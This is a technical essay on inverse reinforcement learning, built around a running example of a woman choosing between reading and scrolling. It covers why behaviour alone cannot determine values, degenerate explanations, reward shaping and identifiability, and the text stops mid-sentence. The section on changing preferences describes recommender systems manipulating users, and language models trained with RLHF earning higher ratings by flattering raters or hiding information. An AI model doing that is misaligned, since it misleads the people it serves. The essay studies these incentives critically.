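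One could instead assume that the person's choices converge to a Boltzmann policy. Each evening, Dana chooses by Boltzmann's formula using her current estimates of what reading and scrolling are worth, and those estimates approach the true values fast enough for their average error to shrink to zero. The share of evenings she spends on each option then approaches the probability that the formula gives for her true values.

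The observer can now work backwards from the proportions. With two options, the estimates are

value of reading = m + ln(share of reading / share of scrolling) / (2β)

value of scrolling = m − ln(share of reading / share of scrolling) / (2β)

where m is the average of the two values. Choices contain no information about m, since adding 5 to both values would leave Dana's behaviour unchanged. The observer has to fix it by convention, which is called a normalisation. The observer also has to know β.

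Suppose that β is 1 and that Dana's true values are still 1 and 0.4. Once she has learned them, she will read on about 65% of evenings, and if the observer sets m to 0.7, the formulas will eventually return 1 and 0.4. They get there slowly because they count her early choices as heavily as her later ones. If she settles at 65% right after her two months of mostly scrolling, the observer will continue until about evening 140 to conclude that she prefers scrolling. After 1,000 evenings, the estimated gap between the two values is 0.51, still short of the true 0.6.

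The Boltzmann assumption lets an observer infer more than vanishing regret does, because it makes the person's worse choices informative. Someone with vanishing regret may almost stop choosing the worse option, or never try it, and the observer then can't tell how much worse it is. A Boltzmann chooser keeps choosing it at a rate that depends on how much worse it is. If the option is very unattractive, there may still be few such choices to learn from. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for the estimated rewards becomes looser as the least popular option is chosen less often.

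Neither assumption implies the other. If Dana settles into reading on 65% of evenings, she loses 0.6 on each of the other 35% forever, so her average regret approaches 0.21 rather than zero. The Boltzmann assumption is also psychologically demanding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, which people with limited time and attention cannot do.

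### Whose values should count?

If a person's values change, an observer could know them perfectly at every moment and still not know which to serve. Carroll and colleagues study this problem by assuming that the observer knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how an AI system's actions lead from one to another. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories in his feed or leave him alone. At first he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing them turns him into a believer, who rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

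The best policy depends on whose ratings count. Over three steps, the total scores are as follows.

| Whose ratings count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by the earlier Bob's ratings. Under either of the other two standards, it should turn him into a believer, even though he objects at the start. Those two standards reward manipulation because the system can score well by changing the rater into someone who is easy to please.

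The choice is relevant to existing systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over time comes closest to using the user's ratings at each step. They liken standard RLHF to using only the final ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A language model can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Restricting a system to short-term rewards can help, because changing someone often lowers reward at first. In Bob's case, influence yields a net gain under step-by-step ratings only from the third step onward. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to avoid it.

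Relying on the earlier self also causes problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his ratings, it will keep him a believer even if he later starts to doubt. This standard also doesn't always remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves his earlier self will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he is unhappy.

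Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The most cautious allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a believer, since his original self objects. It also rules out much that people might welcome, and often leaves doing nothing as the only policy allowed.

These are toy examples without data from real people, and their results depend on the numbers chosen. If the believer rated conspiracy theories at 10 instead of 100, showing them would never be worthwhile under step-by-step ratings, because he would enjoy them no more than his earlier self enjoyed being left alone. Comparing the two selves' enjoyment requires putting their ratings on a common scale, the same difficulty that arises between Dana and her flatmate.

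Even with a common scale, the ratings do not determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same ratings, in which a personal trainer app can nudge a tired woman scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad and wants the app to keep doing it. Many people would side with the earlier self in Bob's case and the later self in hers, and no rule based only on the ratings can support both judgments. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether Bob was deceived, but they doubt that anyone could list every such fact in advance. Deciding which facts make a change legitimate also requires a normative assumption.

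### What has to be assumed about change

To infer changing preferences, an observer has to add an assumption about time. The simplest is that the person's values stay fixed within some window, such as a month. Differences between answers to the same question within the window are then noise, and the observer can use them to estimate how noisy the person's answers are. A short window makes this assumption more plausible but contains less data. If Dana's assistant treats each month separately, the 95% intervals for her scrolling rate are about 63–90% in the first month and 42–75% in the second. They overlap, so the assistant can't be confident that anything changed.

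A second possibility is to assume a law for how values change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a person's estimates converge to fixed values, so early mistakes eventually stop mattering. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn the law from data instead. The observer fits a reward function to people in each state of mind, then uses many people's histories to estimate how one state leads to another. This works only if people in the same state of mind share a reward function, everyone follows the same law, and the observer can tell which state each person is in. Dana's assistant would have to assume, for example, that other people who took up crime novels changed in the way she is changing.

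The observer can also try to measure what causes the change. If Dana's assistant notes when her friends are travelling, it can check whether she scrolls less on those evenings. To measure its own influence, it needs to know what she would have done without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's reward function evolves with the system and how it would have evolved had the system done nothing. What doing nothing means is less clear for a feed that must always show something than for reminders, which the assistant could send or withhold at random. If Dana reads on 50% of evenings with a reminder and 30% without one, then reminders raise her rate of reading by 20 percentage points, assuming each reminder affects only the evening on which it arrives.

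That last condition fails if the reminders are changing her values, because yesterday's reminder would then affect tonight's choice even when the assistant stays silent. The assistant would have to stop the reminders for several weeks and see whether she keeps reading. If she does, the reminders have had a lasting effect, but she may have formed a habit, discovered that she likes crime novels, or come to care about different things.

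## Why can behaviour alone not settle what a person wants?

Dana's assistant can't tell what its reminders changed, and more evidence of her behaviour alone would not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and how each action would change the person's circumstances. For Dana, that includes evenings with and without reminders, evenings when she is tired, and evenings that will never happen. Watching her longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything she does. The observer has her whole policy, π, but still has to find the reward function R and the planner p behind it.

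The argument assumes that each situation leads to one definite action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the description of a situation can include everything that happened before it. Dana's 70% could come from a definite rule. Say that she scrolls whenever her phone is within reach, reads whenever it is in another room, and has it within reach on 70% of evenings. Her policy is then

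π(phone within reach) = scroll

π(phone in another room) = read

### Every reward function fits

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π for every reward function. This planner is allowed because a planner can be any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, including one that ignores the rewards.

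Dana's evenings therefore fit a reward function that gives 1 to reading and 0.4 to scrolling. They also fit one with the numbers swapped, and one that rewards her only for throwing away her phone. The second half of the theorem is that, for every planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes such a planner will always find a reward function to match, so finding one is no evidence that the assumption is correct.

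Even when an observer assumes that a person is rational, some ambiguity about rewards remains, but watching the person in more environments can remove much of it. Without that assumption, more environments can't help, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every environment.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a short blog version of the argument, describes a simple machine that presses one button repeatedly until someone outside flips a switch, then presses a different button. Even an observer who knows the machine's entire program could describe what it wants in three ways. It may want to press the original button, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted to press the other button all along, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure. An observer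 could describe Dana's reminders in the same three ways.

### Three degenerate explanations

Most of the pairs that fit Dana's behaviour are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three of these that are also very easy to construct, and call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function for Dana | Proof that the pair gives π |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π for any reward function | 0 for everything | The planner outputs π for every reward function, so it does for this one |
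| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Phone within reach: scrolling 1, reading 0. Phone in another room: reading 1, scrolling 0 | In each situation, what she does is the only action worth 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Phone within reach: scrolling −1, reading 0. Phone in another room: reading −1, scrolling 0 | In each situation, what she does is the only action worth −1 |

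An assistant that believed the indifferent pair would conclude that nothing matters to Dana, so it could do anything with her evenings. If it believed the greedy pair, it would conclude that everything she does is perfect and that she needs no help. If it believed the anti-greedy pair, it would conclude that everything she does is the worst thing she could have done. It would then bring her a book when the phone was within reach, which might look helpful, but it would also bring her the phone when she had settled down to read.

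The greedy pair is the least strange of these because it is a crude version of revealed preference that assigns a reward to whatever the person does. In this extreme form, the assumption that people choose what they want implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail.

Under each degenerate pair, Dana makes a mistake either every evening or never. Her loss compared with the best choice is 0 every evening under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 every evening under the anti-greedy pair. Most people would instead distinguish between evenings. They might say that reading is worth 1 to her and scrolling 0.4, and that she picks the better option unless the phone is within reach. On this account, she loses 0.6 on evenings when the phone is near and nothing on the others. To help her, an assistant needs to know which evenings are mistakes, and her policy does not contain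 that information.

### What ignorance of the reward function costs

If the assistant can't learn Dana's reward function, it might still look for a way of acting that turns out tolerably whatever she wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for a robot whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by putting the planner in place of the faulty sensor.

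The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the mirror image of R be 1 − R, so that whatever is good under one is bad under the other. Both fit Dana's behaviour, because every reward function does. Now let the assistant follow any policy for t evenings. If it earns a total of G under R, it earns t − G under the mirror image. Write M for the highest total that any policy could earn under R, and m for the lowest. The assistant's regret is then

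regret under R = M − G

regret under the mirror image = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. If we choose the R that makes M − m largest, we see that no policy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

Suppose the assistant controls where Dana's phone is for ten evenings, and so whether she reads. If reading is worth 1 and scrolling 0, six evenings of reading give a regret of 4. If scrolling is worth 1 and reading 0, the same six evenings give a regret of 6. Splitting the evenings equally gives a regret of 5 in both cases, and every other plan has a higher worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for regret measured as a share of the attainable value. In its two-state example, the best an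 agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of that value.

An assistant that commits to one reward function can do worse than this. If it arranges ten evenings of scrolling and Dana valued only reading, its regret is the full 10. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction. That is right for an assistant that commits to the wrong reward function, but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum.

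The bound concerns the worst case, and a designer may object that the worst case is unlikely. To say how unlikely, the designer needs probabilities for planners as well as for reward functions. Suppose that Dana is equally likely to value reading or scrolling more. Suppose also that, with her phone in reach, there is a 90% chance that she is someone who always picks what she values more and a 10% chance that she is someone who always picks what she values less. She scrolls. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she values scrolling more is

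(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This is the 90% that the designer put in. A million evenings of scrolling would not change it, nor would they change a starting figure of 50%.

### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data equally well. If Dana has always scrolled when her phone was in reach, her record fits both the rule that she always will and the rule that she will stop next Tuesday. Most people prefer the first rule because it is simpler, a principle known as Occam's razor. A preference for simplicity gets around many theorems of this kind in machine learning, so one might hope it would also identify Dana's true reward function.

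Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They argue that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. One short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) recovers Dana's policy from any pair that fits her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of these is much more complex than the policy.

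To use invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for Dana's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these steps adds at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest pair, whichever pair that is.

Flipping signs is also cheap. Take the explanation on which Dana values reading at 1 and scrolling at 0.4 but can't resist a phone within reach. Now make both values negative, so that reading is worth −1 and scrolling −0.4, and give her a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before doing what the original planner would have done. In symbols,

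−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is unchanged. But in this version scrolling is the better option, and the evenings when she reads are her mistakes. An assistant that acted on this version would leave the phone beside her every night. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the reversals replace "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and 1 with −1 in the reward function.

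The proofs of these results assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Program length depends on the language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible account of Dana is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A language with a ready-made command for present bias would favour explanations that use present bias, and choosing it for that reason would itself be a normative assumption.

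Even small differences in the length of the extra instructions can matter. The usual way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve an explanation's weight for each additional bit. A difference of 10 bits would then favour the shorter of two explanations by about 1,000 to 1, even if both were a million bits long. So simplicity might separate Dana from her mirror image, but the result would depend on small details of the language used to write the explanations, and nothing ensures that the shorter one would be true. A reviewer of the submitted paper, in a report published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), raised a related worry that without a limit on the length of the extra instructions, an enormous number of other pairs may count as "simplest" alongside the degenerate ones. The same reviewer thought that the regret theorem added little to the earlier one by Everitt and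 colleagues and that the paper's main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Otherwise, a search for the simplest explanation might find the sensible one. They offer this claim as a conjecture rather than a theorem because nobody can say formally which explanations are sensible.

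Their main reason is that such a pair must contain a lot of information about mistakes. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to reflect contingent judgements about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choices are rational in Allais's problems, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values and have not found one.

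These reasons do not fully support the conclusion. They suggest that the sensible explanation is complex, but Dana's policy is complex too. If her brain contains something like a reward function and a biased planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by running those two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would contain that same program plus extra instructions.

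Comparing what the programs have to produce narrows the gap. A program for the sensible pair determines both her behaviour and the size of her mistake in every situation. It will be much longer than a program for her behaviour alone unless some short formula calculates the mistakes from the behaviour. People have long failed to find such a formula, which is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is not strong, because they have hardly ever searched by trying programs in order of length. The conjecture is plausible but less secure than the rest of the argument. If it is false, the argument from reversed signs still holds, with the caveat about small differences in length.

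Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because someone could also "explain" the physical world by an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and physicists don't worry about this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which is right. With preferences it does make a difference. The greedy and anti-greedy accounts of Dana predict the same evenings, but an assistant acting on the greedy account would leave her alone, while one acting on the anti-greedy account would interfere with everything she did.

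Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising explanations that take long to compute counts against the greedy planner, which has to check every available action against the policy to find the one with the reward. The indifferent planner has no such delay, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two pairs if planners can read the program that computes the rewards. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows a Dana who is indifferent on some evenings and greedy on the rest, in whatever proportion balances the two complexities.

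### Can other evidence narrow the choice of planner?

Nobody believes the anti-greedy explanation, that Dana sets out each evening to do the worst thing she can. The theorem is consistent with some explanations being more believable than others, but it implies that the reason for disbelieving this one has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. Even a mild restriction, such as "people are at least weakly rational", is a normative assumption, and how much it settles depends on its exact form. If it means that Dana picks the better option on most evenings, she prefers scrolling. If it means only that she picks the better option when nothing tempts her, she may prefer reading, but someone has to say what counts as a temptation.

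Natural selection does not supply the missing restriction by itself, because it acts on what creatures do. The anti-greedy Dana eats, sleeps and avoids traffic exactly as the ordinary one does, so she would survive just as well despite pursuing the worst outcome. A more careful proposal treats human biases as good ways of using limited mental effort in the environments where people evolved, so that evolutionary history would indicate what the planner is like. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely hard in practice. It also assumes that people roughly aim at reproductive success, which they do not.

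Evidence from the brain is more promising, because two people can do the same thing by different mental steps. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

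If Alice were a computer program, an observer could look inside. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. The internal steps could therefore distinguish the two versions even when they act the same. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and brains have no labels. A neuroscientist would need to decide which activity counts as wanting something and which as expecting it. They could assume, for instance, that wants change more slowly than beliefs, and look for parts of the brain that fit. This might work well, but the conclusion would depend partly on that assumption.

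The brain may also contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asked why we shouldn't just say that the button-pressing machine has no values, as we would of a retractable pen. The commenter suggested that a reward function properly belongs only to something that, like a chess computer, predicts the results of its actions and picks the one that scores best. The author replied that many human values are like the machine's, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them. If so, restricting the method to agents that work like chess computers would leave out a good part of what people care about.

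### Asking people, and trusting what they agree on

Dana telling the assistant that she wants to read would not settle the question, because speaking is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes her answer to every question the assistant could ask. The greedy pair explains her answers as it explains her evenings, by giving her one reward for saying that she wants to read and another for scrolling. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to hearing a dishonest politician's speech. An algorithm could predict every word without treating any of it as information about what the politician wants.

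This limits what feedback can achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann, among others, for the claim that one generally can't robustly identify rewards from demonstrations. It recommends interactive feedback, partly because a system can then choose questions that distinguish between possible preferences. Such questions help when the system has a sound human model but too little data. They don't remove the problem here, because the system needs a human model to interpret the answers.

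Comparing people's answers with their actions may reduce how much a system has to assume. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests looking at where people's approval of an action differs from their own behaviour. If Dana has the same preferences when she approves of reading as when she scrolls, a bias must affect her approval, her scrolling or both. Martin expects that a system would still need explicit information about what counts as a bias, but perhaps much less of it. The method relies on her preferences staying the same in both cases, and someone still has to decide where the bias lies.

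The most persuasive objection is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If Dana's friends can see that she would rather be reading, the problem can't be insoluble. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. Dana's behaviour alone can't establish what she wants, so friends who agree about it must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. This reply is convincing, and encouraging because it means that usable assumptions exist, but it does not show that those assumptions are correct. The friends' agreement about Dana may come only from a shared view that reading is more respectable.

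We don't yet know how hard it would be to give a machine these assumptions. Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples are enough, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias. Once an algorithm has a rough model of what a preference is, it can treat what people write as evidence about their minds, and so use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels to refine that model. Language models are already trained on such texts, so they may offer a way to test this.

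In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring has almost the same form as a taste, since both change how much a person will pay for something, while hindsight bias is quite different from both. An algorithm that learned from a few labels might therefore classify some biases as preferences, and each correction would fix only similar cases. Having the algorithm use the human ability to interpret other people would not necessarily help, because that ability may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain. To identify it, the algorithm might already need to understand people as people do.

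## When can preferences be recovered from someone who chooses rationally?

Suppose Dana's assistant already knows her planner, so it knows that she either always picks the best option or follows Boltzmann's formula with a β of 1. This rules out explanations in which she tries to do the worst thing she can, but some ambiguity remains because her choices also have consequences. Dana may open a novel because she enjoys first chapters or because she looks forward to the rest of the book.

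To allow for consequences, we need the long-run value of an action, usually written Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

Here s is Dana's situation, a is her action and s' is the situation that follows. V(s') is what that situation is worth to her if she acts well from then on, E averages over what might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that measures how much she discounts the future. With β at 1, Boltzmann's formula then gives

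ln(P(a) / P(a')) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

for any two actions a and a' in the same situation. Choice probabilities therefore reveal only differences in long-run value. As Rawat and Rust recount, economists knew by the early 1990s that this is too little to recover the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The observer is short of one number for every situation.

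### Moving rewards from one evening to another

Take any function h that gives a number to each situation, and change the rewards to

r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s)

Behaviour stays the same whatever h is. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this for perfectly rational agents in 1999 and called the change potential-based shaping. When Dana acts, the change adds the discounted h of the situation she is about to enter, and once she is there it subtracts that situation's h. Over a whole sequence of evenings these amounts cancel, except for the h of the situation she started in. Every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

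For example, let γ be 0.9, and let A be the situation where Dana isn't in the middle of a book. She can stay in A by scrolling, for a reward of 1, or move to B by struggling through the opening of a novel, for a reward of 0. In B she is absorbed in an endless series of novels and gets a reward of 2 every evening. Let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10.

| | True rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A (scroll) | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
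| Go to B (start a novel) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| An evening in B | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 1 |
| Total from always staying | 10 | 10 |
| Total from going at once | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 |
| If "go" leads back to A: total from always staying | 10 | 10 |
| If "go" leads back to A: total from always going | 0 | 90 |

Under both sets of rewards, going tonight is best, and it beats scrolling tonight and then going tomorrow by the same amount, 18 − (1 + 0.9 × 18) = 0.8. If Dana follows Boltzmann's formula, she will start a novel on 69% of the evenings she spends in A, and the assistant could not learn which rewards are hers from any number of such evenings.

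In the last two rows, the environment changes. Dana's library app now lends only opening chapters, so she can't continue any novel she starts. Scrolling is now the best choice under her true rewards, but under the altered rewards it is best to read an opening chapter every night, because they assign to that chapter pleasure that came from the rest of the book. An assistant that used the altered rewards would get her a total of 0 when she could have had 10.

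Rawat and Rust describe a similar result in simulation. Justin Fu and colleagues had a learning system imitate a four-legged robot "ant" and then move with two of the legs disabled. A method whose learnt reward included facts about the original body failed completely. Another method learnt the shaping term separately and discarded it, and the robot developed a new crawling gait using the remaining reward.

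### The exact extent of the ambiguity

Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity that Boltzmann choices leave. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any values assigned to the situations, exactly one reward function produces both. They use a version of Boltzmann rationality in which a situation is worth slightly more if it offers several attractive options. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is the same with or without this feature. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces Cao and colleagues' result to econometric work published in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to situations and actions that vary continuously, such as the position of a car.

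One member of the family gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These rewards fit perfectly, and they make every future situation worth exactly 0, so they describe someone who never looks ahead. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It can be constructed for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that every such policy has a Boltzmann explanation. So here too, a perfect fit is not evidence that the human model is correct.

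If Dana always picks the best option, her behaviour reveals even less. Suppose the assistant knows that scrolling is worth 1 and starting a novel is worth 0, and wants to learn what an evening in B is worth. If Dana is perfectly rational and always starts a novel, the assistant learns only that an evening in B is worth more than about 1.11, the point at which starting a novel beats scrolling forever. If her choices instead follow the Boltzmann formula and she starts a novel on 69% of evenings, the assistant can calculate that an evening in B is worth exactly 2. As when she was still learning, her lapses reveal how much worse an option is, but only if they follow the formula.

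The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves that choices identify the difference in value between any two policies, even though they don't identify the rewards. In the example, both sets of rewards make going at once worth 8 more than always staying. The same theorem lets a platform predict how people would respond if it removed one of their options, and how much value they would lose.

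The theorem holds only if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. With a γ of 0.4, scrolling would have a value of 1.67 and starting a novel 1.33 under Dana's true rewards, but 1.67 and 9.67 under the altered ones. So an assistant that learns rewards from an impatient person can't safely combine them with a more patient discount factor.

### What would fill the gap

To recover the rewards themselves, an observer has to add assumptions. Dana's choices in A supply one equation:

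(1 − γ) × start + γ × absorbed − scroll = 0.8

where "start", "absorbed" and "scroll" are the rewards for starting a novel, for an evening in B and for scrolling. The left side is the advantage of starting a novel tonight over waiting one more evening. There are three unknown rewards, or four unknowns if γ is included.

**Knowing the reward for one action in every situation** supplies the one missing number per situation. Economists call this action an anchor action. If the assistant knows that the reward is 1 for scrolling and 2 for an evening in B, the equation correctly gives 0 for starting a novel. But if it wrongly assumes that the reward for an evening in B is 1, the equation gives 9. These are the altered rewards in the table, and they lead to the same bad advice about the library app. The error can't be detected from the data because the fit is still perfect, and Rawat and Rust warn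 that the assumption is far from innocuous.

Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online and pay for some episodes. The researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 from then on. This let them separate enjoyment of the present episode from anticipation of later ones, and predict what would happen if the platform moved its paywalls. The model's results favoured leaving weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones. The anchor would fail if quitting were worth more at some times than at others. For example, if readers quit at midnight because they want to sleep, researchers using this anchor will infer that episodes are less enjoyable at midnight.

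Van der Laan and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption is also enough, namely that the observer knows the average reward in each situation for some specified mix of actions. The observer might get these averages from a separate experiment in which people report how much they enjoyed randomly assigned options. But the averages have to be right in every situation, or the same kind of error returns.

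**A restricted form for the reward function.** An observer might assume that Dana's reward depends on just a few features, such as how gripping the text is and how tired she is, each with a fixed weight. There may then be fewer weights than choice probabilities, so the weights can be identified. The model may also fail to fit, which would be evidence that the assumed form is wrong. Rawat and Rust describe a Danish study of car taxes that uses a structural model of this general kind. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little history from which to predict the effect of a cut. The researchers estimated what car owners want and then simulated a cut. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most people better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

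The restriction can also be false. The guarantee for Fu and colleagues' method assumes that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action, and that each action has one certain result. For Dana, this would mean that scrolling and starting a novel bring the same reward. The equation then makes an evening in B worth 0.89 more than an evening in A. This fits her behaviour exactly, but it implies that she would scroll on half of her evenings once the app lent only opening chapters, when she would actually scroll on 73% of them. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely satisfy the restriction, because actions usually have costs and benefits of their own.

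Dana acts on her expectations, but the assistant sees only the outcomes. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what followed each action.

Suppose instead that Dana expects every novel to grip her, although only one in ten does and the rest leave her back in A. She still starts one on 69% of evenings. An assistant that assumes she knows the odds will attribute this to a strong taste rather than to optimism. It will conclude that an evening in B is worth 3.8 to her, when the true figure is 2.

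When economists know the rewards, they can also use choices to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. By treating a win as worth 1 and a loss as worth 0, the researchers could infer what the players believed about where to aim their serves. An observer usually has to assume either what people want or what they believe to infer the other from their choices.

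**A known discount factor.** If the reward is 1 for scrolling and 0 for starting a novel, the equation reduces to γ × absorbed = 1.8. Dana may be patient, with a γ of 0.9, and get a reward of 2 from an evening in B, or she may be impatient, with a γ of 0.6, and enjoy novels more, with a reward of 3. Researchers often assume a value for γ. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that γ can itself be identified under rational expectations if the rewards satisfy certain restrictions, but this replaces the assumption about γ with assumptions about expectations and rewards.

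### Watching people in more than one environment

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the assistant also watches Dana while the app lends only opening chapters. Both actions now lead back to A, so the future cancels out and her choices depend only on what each action pays tonight. She scrolls on 73% of evenings, which means that scrolling pays 1 more than starting a novel. Putting this into the earlier equation gives

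0.9 × (absorbed − start) = 1.8

so an evening in B pays 2 more than starting a novel. The assistant now knows all three rewards up to a constant that it could add to each of them. Such a constant makes no difference to what Dana should do in either environment.

Cao and colleagues prove that if someone with fixed rewards follows the Boltzmann model in two environments that differ enough, their behaviour identifies the rewards up to an added constant. The environments differ enough if any other change to the rewards would alter behaviour in at least one of them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments meet this requirement. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a perfectly rational agent instead and finds that an experimenter who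 can design environments freely needs only a few to identify the rewards up to an added constant and scale.

Small differences between environments are of little use in practice. If the app lent whole novels 95% of the time and only the opening chapter otherwise, Dana would start a novel on 68.8% of evenings, while someone with the altered rewards would do so on 69.8%. It would take about 8,500 evenings, or 23 years, for that gap to reach twice its standard error. If the app lent only opening chapters, a few evenings would be enough to tell the two apart, because someone with the altered rewards would almost never scroll. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the rewards.

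The method also requires Dana's rewards to stay the same when her environment changes. If a month of opening chapters puts her off novels, the assistant will combine equations that describe two different sets of preferences. The assistant can sometimes detect this, because no single reward function fits her choices in both environments. This makes the approach more testable than an anchor action, which always produces an answer.

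Differences in patience can do the same work as differences in environment. Suppose Dana's flatmate has the same rewards as she does but a γ of 0.6. He starts a novel on 55% of evenings, which gives

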